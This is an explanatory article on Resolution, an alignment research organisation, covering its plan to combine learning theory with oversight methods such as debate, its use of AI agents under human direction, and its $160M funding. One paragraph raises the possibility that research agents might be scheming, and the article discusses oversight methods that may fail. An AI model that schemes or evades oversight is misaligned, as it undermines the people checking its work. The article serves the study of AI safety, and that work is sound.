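Resolution's founders write in their launch post that, ideally, no one would build superintelligence until people had developed a way to build it and a proof that it would be safe. They expect to settle for much less, because superintelligence may arrive within a few years. But they still want reasons to expect a system to be safe before anyone trains it, and they doubt that the laboratories' mainly experimental work will provide those reasons.

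The founders plan to use agents for theory and experiments together. One group comes from Timaeus, which uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how networks develop during training. Another comes from the AI Security Institute and works on oversight methods such as debate. Studying how networks develop might show when and how developers can influence what a model learns, but it can't determine what they should teach it. Better oversight would help with that. Debate may be safe if both AIs play it perfectly, but ordinary training may never produce AIs that do.

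Combining theory with experiments gives researchers two ways to reject a false result. If experiments and theory each let through one false result in five, only one in 25 will pass both, provided their mistakes are unrelated. The founders go further, writing that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". That holds only for what the proof covers, and they accept that their proofs will concern simplified cases, so each will still need testing. For example, they look for guarantees that hold under certain assumptions about training, then try to bring actual training closer to those assumptions, rather than trying to prove that real neural networks are safe.

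Resolution would keep people in charge of research direction for now. Its founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that today's models lack the best researchers' taste. They plan to start with people and agents working back and forth, have models from different developers check each other's work, and record how experts make their choices so that agents can learn from them. This plan fits the early stages of the path, with more theory to support each step.

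Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the plan's funding, which is $108 million plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years, and say that most of the benefit they expect depends on automation working very well. They aren't confident that it will work in time, even if the agents aren't scheming, partly because mistakes of research taste are hard to catch.

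The organisation could be useful even if it found no solution. The founders stayed outside the AI companies partly because "we might need to yell" if they discover only obstacles. Carlsmith also thinks automated research could produce evidence of danger long before an AI matched the top human experts. A convincing demonstration that a popular alignment method fails on more capable models would be a strong argument for Irving's first choice, and it would be far easier for people to check than a claim that a superintelligence was safe.
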